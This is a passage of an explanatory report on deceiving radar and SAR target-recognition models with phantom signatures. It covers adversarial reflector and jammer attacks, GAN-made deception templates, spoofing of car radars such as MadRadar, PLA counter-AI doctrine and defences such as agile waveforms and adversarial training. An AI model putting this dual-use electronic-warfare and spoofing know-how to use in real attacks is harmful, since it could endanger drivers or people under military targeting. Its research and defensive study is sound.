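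Speed is another obstacle. The attack needed about 0.8 seconds to prepare each signal, while Xing and colleagues say electronic warfare requires a response within microseconds. They plan to explore a generative network that would produce the altered signal in a single step.

### Changing the label of a real vehicle

Lemeire and colleagues studied whether reflectors on and around a vehicle could make a recognition model mislabel it. In earlier simulations, the attacker knew which direction the radar would view the scene from. Their method, SAIPAS, searches for a single arrangement of reflectors that works from many directions. The researchers calculated how the reflectors would scatter the radar pulse, then put the result through the steps a SAR system uses to form an image.

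With full access to the model, the attack produced a wrong label in 40.7 per cent of cases with three reflectors, 69.1 per cent with four and 82.2 per cent with eight. When the researchers placed the reflectors at random, still covering every direction, the rate for four fell to 7.4 per cent. Extra bright spots alone had little effect, so the optimised arrangement was exploiting something about the model.

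Knowing the viewing direction helped even more. When the attacker knew it exactly, one reflector was enough to reach rates as high as 99.2 per cent, although the researchers scored this attack on the same view they had used to prepare it. When the attacker's estimate could be wrong by up to 45 degrees, the rate was 47.3 per cent.

The attacks varied in how well they transferred from one network to another. Arrangements prepared on AConvNet, a small network designed for SAR, fooled the general-purpose network AlexNet 76.9 per cent of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Attacks prepared on other models were less effective when the researchers tried them on different networks, and MobileNetV2, a compact network, was the hardest to fool.

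The simulation leaves out radar energy that bounces between the vehicle and the reflectors, and it doesn't account for parts of the scene blocking one another. It also assumes that the attacker knows the radar's specifications and can position each reflector precisely. If the vehicle moves relative to the reflectors, someone has to realign them. SAIPAS did not test whether reflectors on empty ground could be labeled "tank". If they were, they would be a decoy instead of a phantom.

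A jammer can also make a recognition model mislabel a vehicle. In *An Active Jammer-Based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues simulated a jammer that adds an optimised signal to the vehicle's echo before the radar forms its image. Across six models trained on MSTAR, it caused wrong labels 90.88 per cent of the time on average. The most successful method in their comparison, DeepFool, alters the finished image and reached 94.93 per cent, so limiting the attack to a signal that a jammer might send lowered the success rate by only about four percentage points. When an attack designed for one model was used on another, the highest success rate was 75.57 per cent.

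This approach was also meant to conceal a real vehicle. But it is closer than SAIPAS to creating a phantom, because it shapes a transmitted signal, as a deception jammer does to make false objects. Both approaches have only been simulated, as have all the other physical attacks on SAR recognition that Lemeire and colleagues reviewed.

### False detections as a side effect

A detector has to find objects in a wider scene before anything can label them, so an attack can make it report an object where there is none. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) attacked networks that find ships in SAR images. They weakened the signal in an area around each ship in an optimised pattern, which they believe a carefully controlled jammer could imitate.

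In a test on 100 images, with full access to the detector, the attack raised the share of ships the detector missed from 4.0 to 41.3 per cent. The detector's mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections, fell from 97.9 to 37.2. False detections rose from 0.043 to 1.021 per image.

These false detections are the closest thing to phantoms in the SAR attacks described here, but they were a side effect of maximising the detector's overall error. The researchers did not try to place false ships at chosen points, and they used the known positions of real ships to decide where to alter each image. Under this kind of scoring, a box drawn too far from a real ship usually counts as a false detection, so some of the 102 may not be phantoms. The attack also worked on other detectors, but all belonged to the same widely used family, YOLO.

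*Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) deals with false objects more directly, though at short range. Its attacks use a second transmitter to hide an object, replace it with another or add one that isn't there. The added signal produces an extra peak like one from a real object. The researchers recorded real objects with a small radar and simulated the attacks on those recordings. They judged success by how closely the resulting image matched the intended one. The experiment therefore shows how a false object can enter an image, but not whether it would pass a jamming check or receive a particular label.

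### Imitating the signatures of real objects

The attacks described so far try to make a trained network or imaging system make errors. Generative models can instead learn from examples of real signatures and produce new ones like them. If a phantom returns a faithful copy of a tank's signature, a recognition model that labels it "tank" is working as designed. The deceiver then needs good examples of the object to imitate, but not access to the recognition model or a substitute for it.

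This research uses two kinds of generative model. A generative adversarial network trains two networks against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step, so it can turn pure noise into a new image.

Researchers mostly use these models to make up for the shortage of labelled radar data, but the results still give some idea of how good the imitations are. In *Motion Classification using Kinematically Sifted ACGAN-Synthesized Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*, Erol, Gurbuz and Amin (2020) generated the small frequency shifts that moving limbs add to an echo. They had to filter out signatures that didn't match motions a human body can perform. In *GeoDiff-SAR*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to generate views of aircraft from angles between those already recorded. In *SAR-DisentDM*,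 Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that training on their generated images raised recognition accuracy above that of the best earlier methods.

That last result suggests that generated images can contain the features a recognition model relies on. It is only indirect evidence that such images can deceive a model, because an image can be useful for training and still be recognisable as fake.

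A smaller group of studies generates signatures specifically for deception. These signatures are templates, or pictures of the false object that a jammer is meant to make the radar form. An early example is *Deceptive jamming template synthesis for SAR based on generative adversarial nets* by Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2020). *A GAN-Based Augmentation Scheme for SAR Deceptive Jamming Templates with Shadows* (2023) describes a network that learned from one image of a T-72 tank and produced 48 variations with speckle and a shadow. The researchers also generated 50 images of a truck.

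They compared three of the generated images of each vehicle with the original. The average structural similarity was 95 per cent for the tank and 86 per cent for the truck. Speckle was harder to reproduce, with a similarity of 75 per cent for the tank and 83 per cent for the truck. *Single SAR deception jamming template augmentation scheme based on generative adversarial networks* compares a similar method with a diffusion model and reports that the adversarial network produced more faithful images.

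There is little evidence that such templates would deceive a weapon. Both studies scored their images only on similarity and reported no test against a recognition model, a jamming check or a radar. High similarity to a single original may also mean that the network produced near-copies of one view. A SAR signature changes with the viewing angle, so near-copies might look wrong to a radar at a different angle.

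The jammer also has to turn the template into a radio signal. If its estimate of the radar's settings is wrong, the false object can look blurred, distorted or unnaturally bright. Li and colleagues built their simulated data around seven such mismatches, so a check for jamming could still expose a flawless template because of how the jammer sent it.

A generative model could also learn to produce adversarial signatures directly, though none of the template studies above attempted this. Outside radar, Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024), in *Deceptive Diffusion*, trained a diffusion model to create new images that a classifier mislabels, without starting from an existing image. A radar version would suit a phantom well, since a phantom has no real echo to alter. Their results would be a poor guide to how well a radar version might work, because an ordinary image does not have to survive a matched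 filter or match the radar's viewing angle.

In the same experiments, when only part of the training data contained misleading images, the model produced a similar proportion of misleading images. This is a risk for defenders because someone who tampered with a generative radar model's training data could spread the errors to any recognition model trained on its output.

### Jammers that learn from the radar's reactions

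Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward, would let a jammer adapt during an engagement. The jammer's actions could be different kinds of false signal. It has no access to the opponent's screen, so its reward would have to be based on the radar's behaviour. The deception may be working if the radar keeps its beam on the phantom, but it has probably failed if the radar changes frequency or returns to the real aircraft.

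These reactions reveal something about detection and tracking but much less about the label. A radar might follow a phantom because its recognition model has classified it as a bomber, or because the classification is uncertain and requires more data, and the jammer may not be able to tell which.

The recent studies closest to this idea train the defending radar. In *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (2025), a radar learns to choose its waveforms against a jammer that switches among three kinds of jamming. Part of the radar's reward depends on how clearly its signal stands out from noise and jamming. One of the jammer's strategies is to cycle through the three kinds in order, which is much easier to counter than a jammer that learns.

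*How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers radio communications rather than radar, reports that many earlier studies assumed the jammer ignored what the transmitter did. Defences trained on that assumption fail when a jammer adapts to them. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) therefore treats radar and jammer as opponents that respond to each other, and draws on earlier work that models their contest as a game.

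A learning jammer would have the same problem. If it were trained against a fixed simulated radar, it might fail against one that changes its behaviour, and real engagements offer few chances to practise. Each failed attempt also gives the defender another example of the jammer's signals for training its own models.

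## Whether such signatures work against real radars

False contacts have deceived working radars in both tests and war, but signatures optimised to fool SAR recognition models have so far worked only in simulation. Turning a simulated success into a deception that an armed force could rely on takes several steps, each of which introduces another way to fail.

| Step | What it adds | Public evidence |
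|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nothing physical; a computer supplies both the signal and the radar | Attacks on SAR recognition models and on networks that recognise jamming |
| Laboratory signal | Real transmitters and receivers, often joined by a cable | A phantom emergency stop on a test radar |
| Over-the-air test | Antennas, distance, stray reflections, movement | False obstacles and moving objects on car radars |
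| Test against an unknown system | Settings that the attacker has to work out | MadRadar, on a test radar its developers built |
| Use in war | An opponent who adapts and has other sensors | Jamming, chaff and decoys |

A test result applies only to the parts of the system that the test included. Russian decoys have drawn fire, but from human crews rather than weapons guided by recognition models. The car-radar experiments created false objects for the radar to detect, but none tried to make a recognition model assign a chosen label.

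### False objects on car radars

Researchers can buy car radars, attack them and publish the results, which is rarely possible with military radars. Most car radars transmit chirps, which are signals that rise steadily in frequency. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and it calculates distance from the difference. It calculates speed from small shifts in the echo's phase between one chirp and the next. A second transmitter can therefore create a false object by sending matching chirps with the right delay. The timing must be precise, because an error of 20 nanoseconds moves the false object by 3 metres.

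In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov and Wool (2021) tested an attack in the laboratory using two radios joined by cable. One acted as a car's radar and the other as the attacker, who knew the radar's settings. The radar at first measured a vehicle 60 metres ahead. The attacker then made this vehicle appear to brake at 10 metres per second squared, and the apparent gap closed to zero in about 3.5 seconds. The false speed matched the false distance, so a radar that compared the two would not have detected a mismatch. But because the radios were joined by cable, the attacker did not have to aim an antenna, cope with stray reflections or follow a moving car.

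Three other teams transmitted fake signals through the air. Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Who is in Control?*, attacked the radar on a Lincoln MKZ that their university had equipped for autonomous driving. Ordean and Garcia (2022), in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, placed two automotive-grade radars opposite each other and used one to spoof the other. Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023), in *MadRadar*, built a system that automatically works out the target radar's settings.

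| Experiment | What the attacker knew | Distance from attacker to radar | False objects | Effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The waveform and its timing | 20–25 metres in two of the tests | Obstacles 13–40 metres ahead | Driving software chose to wait, brake or change lane |
| Ordean and Garcia | The basic chirp settings | 4 metres | Several slowly approaching objects | Not tested |
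| Hunt and colleagues | No settings in advance | 15 metres in the stationary tests | Objects at intended distances of 60–200 metres | Not tested |

Only the Lincoln experiment tested how the deception affected driving decisions. In one test, the attackers placed a false obstacle 13 metres in front of the car while it was stopped at a simulated red light, and the driving software kept it stopped after the light turned green. In another, the obstacle appeared 27 metres ahead of the car as it travelled at 50 kilometres per hour, just under two seconds away, and the software decided to brake hard.

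Software made these decisions, and the real car was in much less danger than the scenarios suggest. For safety, the team drove it at about 16 kilometres per hour in an open parking lot, recorded what the attacked radar detected and fed those detections into Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving program. The car also had cameras and a laser scanner, but the procedure that Sun and colleagues describe passes only the radar's detections to Apollo. A system that used all the sensors might have detected from the camera images that the road was empty.

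Komissarov and Wool also object that, as they read the Lincoln tests, the false obstacles moved only because the attackers changed the distance from one moment to the next. A radar that measures speed directly could have detected that the measured speed didn't match this motion. Sun and colleagues do describe a way to falsify the measured speed too, so the objection applies more to how they ran the scenarios than to what their equipment could do.

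Ordean and Garcia attacked a radar without synchronising with it, which earlier work had suggested was necessary. Synchronising is hard even for two radars of the same model because their internal clocks drift apart. Their attacker knew the radar's basic settings, and false objects still appeared and moved towards the radar. The objects moved at well below walking pace, although the paper gives their speed as both about 0.016 metres per second and about 0.5 kilometres per hour, which is nearly nine times faster. The environment added false reflections that the attacker did not control. The attack also raised the background noise enough to hide real objects, which helps an attacker who wants to confuse a radar but might alert a crew.

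### MadRadar and unknown settings

In the first two over-the-air experiments, the attacker started with information that an opponent might not have. MadRadar doesn't need that information. It receives a few of the radar's transmissions, estimates their timing and slope, predicts when the next group will begin, and transmits its own signals. It can add a false object, hide a real one, or do both at once so that a real car seems to jump to a new position and speed.

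Hunt and colleagues report that the estimates were good enough for a successful attack more than 95 per cent of the time. That figure comes from both simulations and physical tests. In simulations of a full-scale car radar, 90 per cent of false objects landed within 1.09 metres of the intended distance, while 90 per cent of trials with the physical prototype came within 9.67 metres. Most of the gap comes from the equipment, because the prototype worked at 1.5 gigahertz instead of the 76 to 81 gigahertz that car radars use, and the test radar it attacked could not separate objects less than about 6 metres apart.

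The team also tested the attack with moving vehicles. The attacker's car drove away at 13 metres per second while the car carrying the test radar followed at 4.5. During the attack, the radar lost the real car and detected a false one approaching. The radar's data was recorded on a computer for later analysis, so no vehicle could react to it.

Duke University's announcement, *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate* (Kingery, 2024), goes further than the paper by describing attacks on "real-world radar systems in actual cars moving at roadway speeds". The team used real cars but its own radar, which ran far outside the band that cars use. MadRadar is therefore good evidence that an attacker can learn a radar's unknown settings quickly (in less than a quarter of a second, according to Kingery), but weaker evidence about the radar in any particular car. The researchers also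 always knew what general type of radar they were facing.

The prototype had two other limits that matter for weapons. It could create a false object only in its own direction, so an attacker who wanted a phantom straight ahead of the radar had to be there too. It also had to predict the radar's next transmission. When the team made the test radar start each group of chirps at a slightly random moment, the false objects no longer appeared where the attacker intended. MadRadar then switched to spreading interference over a wide range of distances and speeds, and the radar, despite its random timing, failed to detect the real car. According to Hunt and colleagues, no radar of this kind on the market in 2023 could vary its chirps in this way.

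### What changes with a military radar

Military radars have long deliberately varied their transmissions. Agile radars, which change their frequency, timing or coding from pulse to pulse, are hard for a system like MadRadar to predict. A jammer can instead copy each pulse as it arrives, but its false targets then appear farther from the radar than the jammer itself. In the Lincoln test, the attackers stood 20 metres from the car and made a false obstacle appear 13 metres from it, which worked because the car's radar repeated its signal. Placing a false target closer than the attacker would probably not work against an agile radar.

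A false signal fades more slowly with distance than a real echo does, but moving the transmitter from 15 metres to 15 kilometres away still cuts the received power by a factor of a million. The signal has to stand out from the receiver's noise, and at long range it may have to reach the receiver while the radar's narrow beam points elsewhere. A bench-top radio would struggle with this, though a purpose-built military jammer might not. Hunt and colleagues say that moving their prototype to the frequencies car radars use would take equipment worth tens of thousands of dollars, which is a much smaller obstacle for an armed force than for a university project.

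Secrecy is harder to overcome. Sun and colleagues assumed that an attacker could read the radar's waveform in its data sheet. Nobody publishes such a sheet for an air-defence radar in its wartime mode, and the recognition model is likely to be at least as well guarded. An opponent may learn the waveform well by recording the radar's transmissions from a distance, but these do not show how the recognition model labels an echo.

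Secrecy also hides successes, because armed forces test jammers against their own radars, and against foreign ones when they can get them, but seldom publish the results. The public record probably understates how well jammers can disrupt a radar's detection and tracking. How far it understates their ability to fool recognition models is unknown.

A military system may also compare readings from several sensors. Hunt and colleagues accept that a car's cameras or laser scanner might expose their false objects, but say this isn't guaranteed, because other researchers have fooled systems that combine cameras with laser scanners.

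### Only simulations for SAR recognition

No comparable experiment exists for the recognition models that label vehicles in SAR images. Lemeire and colleagues write in their SAIPAS paper that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system, and that they found no published, validated test with a real radar in flight.

Researchers call an attack "physical" if they restrict it to changes that a reflector or transmitter could produce, rather than changing pixels at will. The word describes the attack's design, so an attack called physical may have been tested only on a computer.

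A real test would need an aircraft or satellite with a SAR, a vehicle on the ground, reflectors or a transmitter in the right places, and a recognition model trained on images from that radar. Because the radar builds its image from many points along its path, the false signal has to stay correct at all of them. Lemeire and colleagues note that surfaces that change their reflection in response to a radar's signal are still under development, and that the properties of some proposed "SAR stickers" are uncertain.

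A SAR attack might still work. Reflectors and transmitters can change a SAR image, and the simulations model much of the physics involved. But no one has measured how much of an optimised signature's advantage would survive errors in position, timing and the attacker's assumptions about the model.

### The sceptical case

Some researchers doubt that such attacks would be worth an army's trouble. The fullest argument is in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study published by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. It concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. The researchers imagined an enemy trying to conceal a valuable asset from AI that analyses camera images, SAR images and intercepted signals.

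In a field test of the camera case, the team printed patterns designed to disrupt object detection, placed them on and around a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. In digital form, the patterns had cut detection to almost zero on all three models. Outdoors, they could still confuse the models at low altitude, but the effect disappeared above about 30 metres, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly. Surveillance aircraft may be 250 kilometres away, and the researchers estimated that to work at that distance, a pattern would have to be at least as large as a football field.

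For SAR, the researchers pasted images of military vehicles into larger scenes and added the computed reflection of a bright reflector to each vehicle. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32, then rose to 56 after they retrained it on examples with reflectors. Reflectors scattered at random in the scene had no measurable effect. The researchers also noted that a cluster of bright spots attracts attention and may lead the other side to send a camera.

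In the signals case, simple methods worked better than sophisticated ones. A model that identified Mandarin speakers from recordings was right 82 per cent of the time. An optimised attack lowered its accuracy to 70 per cent, while reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, because the optimised attack was designed to fool transcription software. But it supports a broader point that Zhang and colleagues at RAND also make about radar. A transmitter that can put false information into a SAR image may fool people as well as software, so an enemy who has one gains little by limiting it to signals that fool only the software.

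*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) repeats the warning that attacks developed in academic research may fail in real conditions. It adds that for someone who has already broken into a network, ordinary hacking is often an easier way to attack the AI there than a mathematically optimised input.

### How far the doubts apply to phantoms

The RAND team studied hiding and left decoys and false detections for later work, so its conclusion does not settle whether phantom targets are practical. Some of its reasons apply to phantom targets better than others.

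Scale is mostly a problem for attacks on cameras. A printed pattern shrinks in the image as the camera moves away, but a jammer can set the apparent size of a false echo by changing the echo's strength.

Someone hiding an object has to fool the recognition model nearly every time, but someone creating a phantom may only have to fool it until the weapon fires. Zhang and colleagues calculated that even if a pattern hid a vehicle in 99 per cent of video frames, the model would still identify it about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to follow it. A phantom needs enough consistent contacts to form a track, and the number of wrong labels it needs depends on the system's rule for attacking, which the deceiver cannot see. Suppose a model labels a phantom "bomber" in 30 per cent of looks, and each look is independent. If one such label is enough for an attack, the phantom has a 97 per cent chance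 of getting it within ten looks. If the system requires at least seven out of ten, the chance is about 1 per cent.

Retraining is also a good defense against fake signatures, provided that the defender notices the deception. Zhang and colleagues expect that a known attack is often trivial to patch, with development taking days to weeks. They say the time needed to detect an attack is highly variable and depends partly on luck. A defender may notice a phantom target sooner than a hidden vehicle, because a missile fired at the phantom hits nothing, but by then the missile has been wasted.

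Later research has weakened the claim about knowledge more than the others, and the RAND study's own figures already fit it poorly. In a preliminary test on small photographs, an attacker with full access to a model cut its accuracy from 73 per cent to 8 per cent. An attacker who had neither the model's design nor its training data cut it to 18 per cent. Secrecy therefore gave little protection in this test, though the researchers cautioned that results would differ for other systems.

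Later radar work supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues struggled to optimise the positions of three reflectors because their search method kept getting stuck on poor solutions, so they tried positions exhaustively on a few images. SAIPAS found arrangements that worked from many unknown viewing directions, and Xing and colleagues' attack on jamming recognition often transferred to other networks. MadRadar showed that an attacker can measure a radar's settings instead of knowing them beforehand.

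These results counter the objection that an attacker needs near-perfect information, but not the objection about field conditions, because SAIPAS and the jamming study were limited to simulation and MadRadar did not involve a recognition model. The sceptics' SAR test was also a simulation, so neither side has evidence from a real SAR. The strongest remaining sceptical argument is that if a conventional false echo or a cheap decoy already draws fire, a deceiver has little reason to put effort into machine learning until the defender's recognition model starts rejecting the simpler fakes.

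### Chinese doctrine and the Zhurihe exercise

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), already treat an opponent's AI as something to deceive. Singer and Graham (2025) describe the approach, called "counter-AI warfare", in Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*. In May 2025 the PLA's newspaper argued for attacking data, algorithms and computing power together:

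- Against data, troops supply junk or corrupted examples and use coatings and transmitters to give one vehicle the radar, heat or visual signature of another.
- Against algorithms, they use inputs crafted to exploit a model's weaknesses.
- Against computing power, they strike data centres and links, or flood the battlefield with electromagnetic noise so that the opponent's computers waste their capacity.

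In radar deception, the first method covers false identities and corrupted data, and the second includes adversarial signatures. In a 2024 study, PLA researchers listed adversarial attacks on machine-learning models as one option. Chinese companies sell some of the simpler tools, including inflatable decoys of radar vehicles and equipment that generates false target signals. PLA writers also worry about their own side's AI and want commanders to practise overruling it.

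Lyle Goldstein, who directs the Asia programme at the US think tank Defense Priorities, told the South China Morning Post that the movement was going "swiftly in the direction of anti-AI tactics". He named the war in Ukraine as one of the "wake-up calls" behind it. But doctrine and sales brochures show what an armed force wants to be able to do, and are weak evidence that it can.

An exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, comes closer to a test. The Blue force fired at night on what it took to be the Red force's artillery and seemed to destroy it in waves. When Blue began to move its guns, the exercise controllers called a halt and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its firing units. The Red commander later said he had spread decoy guns across the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of units and troops. According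 to Defense One, these deceived Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting, and Blue's fire then revealed where its guns were.

If the account is accurate, imitated signatures drew AI-assisted fire from an opponent that was trying to win, which would make the Zhurihe exercise more realistic than any of the car-radar tests. But the account is a commander's explanation of his own victory in an exercise, where controllers decide which guns count as destroyed. It does not separate the effect on the software from the effect on the people using it, or show how much radar contributed compared with cameras and heat sensors. A convincing dummy gun could have produced the same result against a Blue force with no AI. The account also does not mention signatures optimised with machine learning.

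Combat experience also leaves open whether decoys fool automated classifiers. Maurin, who wants armies to aim decoys at these classifiers, bases his case partly on an episode near Pokrovsk in January 2025. He pretended over the radio to be calling from a trench whose status his side did not know. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker there to check, apparently with a prisoner. The people who intercepted the call had believed it. But he acknowledges that he has only hypotheses about automated classifiers, namely that a decoy may fool one or at least waste its time.

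## How a defender can tell a phantom from a real object

A phantom has to match a real object in everything the defender measures, so each extra measurement gives the deceiver another thing to fake. Defenders can check the signal's timing and coding, how the apparent object moves, whether other radars detect it in the same place, and whether it gives off heat. A decoy passes several of these checks because it is a physical object.

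### Changing the waveform

A jammer that stores a pulse and replays it later depends on the radar sending the same pulse again. An agile radar varies its pulses in an order shared only with its own receiver. The receiver compares each incoming signal with the pulse the radar has just sent, so an old copy no longer matches.

Suppose a radar gives each of 100 pulses a random starting phase, then corrects for it before adding up the echoes. The true echoes line up, so if each has an amplitude of 1, they add to 100. False echoes copied from earlier pulses have the wrong phases, so they mostly cancel and typically add to about 10. Because power is proportional to the square of amplitude, a false echo that arrived as strong as the true one ends up with about 100 times less power.

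Sun and colleagues tested this defence against their own attack on a car radar. With random starting phases, the false obstacle smeared out instead of forming a peak, and with random starting frequencies, the attack had no meaningful effect. But their attacker kept sending the same waveform, so the test doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapts.

A faster jammer, which returns each pulse before the radar sends the next, avoids this problem but can only place false targets farther from the radar than itself. That is enough for range gate pull-off, which Calatrava and colleagues note still works against agile radars. Some even faster jammers send back pieces of a pulse while the rest is arriving. The radar can respond by varying the frequency or code within each pulse, so that the pieces don't add up to a good copy.

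Agility also makes the radar's signal processing harder. Standard processing of irregular pulses produces spurious peaks beside the true one, and these can hide a weak target. Some methods suppress the peaks but need far more computing power. Carefully designed codes take less computing power to process, but they have a pattern that the jammer can learn.

### Checking that the signal fits a real object

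Physical-consistency tests compare features of the echo that are linked in a real object, such as distance and speed, or distance and strength. When an aircraft halves its distance to the radar, its echo becomes 16 times as strong, while the signal from an onboard jammer transmitting at constant power becomes only four times as strong. The radar can't apply this rule strictly, because a real echo also rises and falls as the aircraft turns. To pass these tests, a deceiver has to adjust strength, delay and frequency together and add believable fluctuations.

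The tracker can test whether a contact's motion is plausible. Some trackers keep several explanations of the same contacts and drop those that would require impossible manoeuvres. During a pull-off, for example, one track may split in two, and a simple rule is to treat the farther contact as the likely phantom. The rule backfires if the jammer pulls the gate inwards, because the phantom is then the nearer contact and the radar accepts it as real.

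Fine Doppler structure, such as the pattern that turning blades add to an echo, used to be harder to fake. A jammer that only delays a copy of the radar signal and changes its overall speed doesn't reproduce this pattern. Jammers can now imitate it too, which Calatrava and colleagues describe as an increasingly recognised threat. A missing blade pattern may therefore expose a simple jammer, but a correct one doesn't prove that an aircraft is there.

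The jammer's electronics may also leave traces. Digital memory stores a wave's phase in a limited number of steps, and the rounding adds faint extra frequencies to the copy. Sun and colleagues looked for broader statistical traces. They trained a detector on 3,000 normal signals and reported 98.9 per cent accuracy on 3,000 spoofed ones. The test included no normal signals, so this figure doesn't show how often the detector would reject a true echo.

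Many detection tests depend on knowing well what normal signals look like, and they become less reliable when the jamming is much stronger than the true echo. Neural networks can instead learn from examples to tell phantoms from real objects, but they need a lot of data and may learn quirks of the simulation that produced it. They can also be attacked, as the work on jamming recognisers showed.

### Radars in several places

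Suppose two radars stand 25 kilometres apart, and an aircraft carrying a jammer is 15 kilometres from the first and 20 kilometres from the second. The jammer sends each radar a copy of its pulse 20 microseconds late, which adds 3 kilometres to the measured distance. The first radar places the phantom 18 kilometres away and the second places it 23 kilometres away, each along its own line of sight to the aircraft. These two points are about 4.2 kilometres apart, whereas both radars would place a real object at the same point.

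A jammer on one aircraft can't make two radars see a phantom at the same false position, even by sending each a different delay, because their lines of sight to the jammer cross only at the aircraft. The deceiver generally needs several jammers in different places and must know where the radars are. Calatrava and colleagues describe research in which cooperating jammers work out a radar network's layout and create matching false targets for several radars at once.

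The defender can also compare how the strength of an echo varies at receivers that are far apart. An aircraft scatters radar energy differently in different directions, so its echo varies independently at each receiver, while false echoes from a single jammer tend to rise and fall together.

These comparisons only work where the radars' coverage overlaps. The defender has to buy and protect more sites, link them and align their measurements precisely, and the computing load grows with each receiver. If one centre combines all the data, an attacker can disable the network by destroying it. Processing the data at each site makes the network harder to destroy, but each site may have only part of the data. Comparing radars also does not expose a physical decoy, because every radar correctly detects an object in the same place.

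### Heat, light and passive radar

An infrared camera pointed at a phantom records only the background. To fool the camera, the deceiver has to pay for a decoy that puts something warm in the right place, instead of just transmitting a signal. An optical camera also records shape, so the decoy has to look like the real object at the camera's resolution.

Cloud and smoke can block these cameras even when radar works well, and a camera searching a wide area may miss a small, distant aircraft. An empty image is therefore evidence of a phantom only if the camera would have detected a real object under the same conditions. Checking also takes time, and the ship in the first example had only 50 seconds before the aircraft reached it.

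Passive radar transmits nothing and detects objects from their reflections of signals already in the air, such as television, FM radio and mobile phone transmissions. Lenive (2026), in *Passive radar for detecting aircraft without emitting*, stresses that an ordinary radar reveals its position whenever it transmits. Passive radar gives a jammer no pulse to copy and no transmission by which to locate the receiver. To create a phantom, the jammer would have to forge reflections of a broadcast for a receiver whose position it may not know. Calatrava and colleagues report a proposal to add passive receivers to a radar network as a defence against cooperating jammers. However, passive radar's coverage depends on transmitters that the defender may not control and that an enemy could destroy.

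### Hardening the recognition model

A signal can pass every test of motion and position and still get the wrong label, so the recognition model needs defences of its own. The most common is adversarial training. Developers repeatedly search for the small change to each training image that most increases the model's error, then train the model to label the altered image correctly. The goal is to

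minimise, over θ, the average of max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), with |δ| ≤ ε

where *θ* stands for the model's weights and the other symbols mean the same as in the attacker's formula.

Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained three networks in this way, then attacked them with full access to their inner workings.

| SAR images | Correct without attack (%) | Correct under attack (%) |
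|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles, ten classes | 92–98 | 75–84 |
| Ships, five classes | 45–55 | 39–42 |

The best hardened network still mislabelled about one attacked vehicle in six, even though the changes were no larger than those it had trained on. The ship networks were wrong about half the time without any attack, partly because the dataset had far more examples of some classes than others.

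Adversarial training often requires a larger network, which is a problem on a small satellite or a missile. Wickramasinghe and colleagues shrank one vehicle network about eighteenfold, which lowered its accuracy under attack by 2.3 percentage points. On a specialised chip, all three compressed vehicle networks processed an image in under half a millisecond, so an adversarially trained model need not be too slow to use.

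A second approach changes the images given to the recognition model rather than the model itself. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used a generative model to redraw each vehicle from several angles, had the recognition model label every view, and took a majority vote. The idea is that a deceptive change calculated for one image is unlikely to still fool the model after the redrawing.

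On 500 images of military vehicles, the strongest general-purpose attack cut the undefended model's accuracy from 90 per cent to zero. The defence raised accuracy under that attack to 82 per cent with one redrawn view and 94 per cent with ten. Against an attack that added three artificial bright reflections, ten views raised accuracy from 31 to 86 per cent. The drawback is that the system must generate each view before labelling it. Brignac and colleagues left for later work the hardest test, in which an attacker knows about the defence and designs the signature to survive it.

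These studies measured whether a model could still identify a real vehicle in an altered image. Neither defence would stop a faithful imitation of a tank's signature, because a good model should label it "tank". The attacks were digital or simulated, like all those Lemeire and colleagues reviewed, so these defences have no field record either.

### Rejecting unfamiliar signatures

Most recognition models assign every object to one of the classes they were trained on, even if it is unlike anything in their training data. Open-set recognition adds an "unknown" label. This could catch a crude phantom or a new kind of decoy, but a deceiver can avoid the label by making the fake signature resemble a familiar class.

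The option is still unreliable. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes a test in which models were trained on seven types of military vehicle and then tested with three others added. Every method performed worse when the unknown types were included. *TriScore* (2026) gives more precise figures for ordinary images. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, its detector also accepted 50 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average, and a leading competing method accepted 48 per cent. Results depended heavily on the type of image. One older method accepted 9 per cent of unfamiliar handwritten digits but 75 per cent of unfamiliar small photographs.

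Letting a model adapt in the field creates another risk. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested methods that update a model as new images arrive. The methods had trouble staying accurate on known classes while rejecting unknown ones, and some unknown images were used in the updates. These tests also used ordinary images rather than radar data, but a radar model updated the same way might learn from phantoms.

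### GARD, SABER and red-team testing

DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) aimed to find defences against broad categories of attack, because most defences worked only against particular attacks, and to test them in realistic scenarios. The public products listed in DARPA's *GARD* are mainly tools for researchers: a platform for repeatable tests, a toolbox of attacks and defences, a collection of images containing physical adversarial patches, and sample defences to practise on.

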